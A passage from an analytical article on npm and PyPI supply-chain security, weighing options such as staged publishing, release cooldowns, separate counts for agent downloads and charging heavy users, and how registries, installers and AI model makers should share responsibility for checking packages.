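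Staged publishing is still optional on npm, and PyPI's version has to wait for a new technical standard. Staged publishing also requires a maintainer to approve every release, which is tedious for a project that releases daily and provides little protection if the maintainer gets used to approving releases without looking at them.

A stricter approach would require publishers to prove their legal identity. This would make it harder to open hundreds of accounts, but it would exclude people who need to stay anonymous, and the registry would have to protect the identity documents it collected. Criminals can also pay someone else to register. Small publishers might decide that sharing a package isn't worth the trouble.

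Proof of identity does not show that the code is safe. Tanaka and colleagues cite the 2024 attack on the compression tool XZ Utils, in which the attacker won the maintainer's trust over a long period before adding a backdoor.

### Separating automated downloads

Registries could publish separate download counts for automated builds, coding agents and people. Installers would have to label their requests, since today's logs don't make this distinction. Separate counts would have made the faked npm downloads described earlier look less impressive, but the attackers could have changed their script to label its requests as coming from a person.

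Counting downloads by AI agents separately from other downloads would probably do little for security, since extra downloads didn't measurably attract users in a field experiment on PyPI. The better reason to do it is to show researchers and maintainers how much use comes from agents. Registries should publish only totals, because detailed records could reveal what a particular company installs.

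### Charging heavy users

Most of these measures need staff, and PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. A five-minute review of each of the roughly 25,000 packages that PyPI gained in March 2026 would have taken about 2,080 hours, a month's work for 13 full-time reviewers, and would still have left every later release unchecked.

PyPI depends heavily on outside grants, which can end. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports the work of PyPI's safety engineer, and the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, paid for PyPI's second security audit. GitHub, which owns npm and belongs to Microsoft, can afford more staff, but how much it spends on a free service is a business decision.

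Charging the companies that download the most would provide steadier income. PyPI's yearly traffic is on the scale of exabytes. At a tenth of a cent per gigabyte, each exabyte (a billion gigabytes) that PyPI could charge for would bring in $1 million, enough to pay several engineers.

Charging heavy users would be difficult because anyone can download packages without an account, so PyPI often can't tell whom to bill. Requiring heavy users to log in would break many automated builds, at least at first. Some companies would avoid the charge by keeping their own copies of packages, which would reduce PyPI's traffic but also its income. Neither registry has announced such a charge. Asking the largest users for voluntary contributions would be simpler, though companies could easily decline.

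### Comparing the options

| Option | What it would have helped against | Main cost | Strongest objection | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve or hold invented names | One malicious npm package | A short review queue | Prevents very few known attacks | Worth doing on a small scale |
| Use logs of missing packages | A name like huggingface-cli | Handling sensitive data | A leak would help attackers | Worth testing privately |
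| Cooldown for new releases | LiteLLM and Axios hijacks | Later bug fixes | Relies on others to find malware | Best supported, if on by default |
| Limit mass publishing | Spam from a single account | Exceptions for large projects | Attackers open more accounts | Use limits but not fees |
| Stronger proof of publisher | Shai-Hulud and its variants | Approving every release | Doesn't show that code is safe | Extend staged publishing, avoid identity documents |
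| Separate automated downloads | Faked download counts | Changes to installers | Scripts can send false labels | Useful mainly for research |
| Charge heavy users | No attack directly | Accounts and billing | Disrupts anonymous installs | Try voluntary payments first |

### Who should be responsible

Past incidents give some support to the view that existing measures are enough, since the most serious attacks relied on stolen accounts, not invented package names. ReversingLabs, a security company, found 43% less malware on PyPI in 2025 and links the decline to measures such as two-factor login and trusted publishing. But it believes these measures drive attackers to less protected registries, so total malware across registries may not have fallen.

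This position is a stronger argument for finishing the current plans than for stopping here. Until about January 2027, an attacker who steals certain types of npm token can still publish a release without anyone's approval. Better account protection also doesn't address packages that were malicious from the start.

Others argue that registries need rules designed for automated consumers. npm partly follows this reasoning when it requires maintainers to declare security tools that resemble malware, because packages are typically "installed and executed automatically" and not browsed for research. An agent may never see a warning on the registry page. PyPI's machine-readable project status is more useful if the installer acts on it.

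A registry can't reliably tell an agent from a person, so any rule for agents will apply to everyone. This favours measures that also make sense for people, such as blocking install scripts by default, over those that would make ordinary installation slow or complicated just because agents are careless.

A third view is that responsibility lies with the makers of assistants and installers, who can check a package just before installation. They can also see things the registry can't, such as what the user asked for and whether the package name came from the user or the model. GitHub now sells companies a version of this check. *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026) describes a filter that can block both new versions and known malware. The filter covers coding agents as well as developers and build servers, according to *GitHub Puts a Firewall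 Between npm and Your CI Runners* (Smith, 2026).

These checks have to do more than confirm that a package exists. Raj and Sahu's second check relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub. An attacker can add a link in a minute, and an honest beginner's package will often have only one maintainer. If every assistant used such a rule, new publishers could be shut out even though the registry had accepted them. People who run open models on their own computers may also have no check at all, so registries can't rely on assistants alone to check packages.

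It makes sense to give each task to whoever already has the information it requires. Registries have records of who published a package, when it appeared and which nonexistent packages people request, so they should verify publishers and hold suspicious registrations. Installers have access to a project's existing dependencies, so they are the best place for cooldowns on new releases and limits on install scripts. Assistant makers should check that a package fits the request and record where its name came from, so that investigators can trace an attack.

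Assistant makers could also send the registries a private list of the package names that their agents try to install and can't find. This would take them little effort and give the registries better evidence than test prompts do. npm would first need a suitable way to receive the list. When Churilov tried to report invented names in April 2026, its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent such reports to a bug bounty programme that wasn't designed for them.
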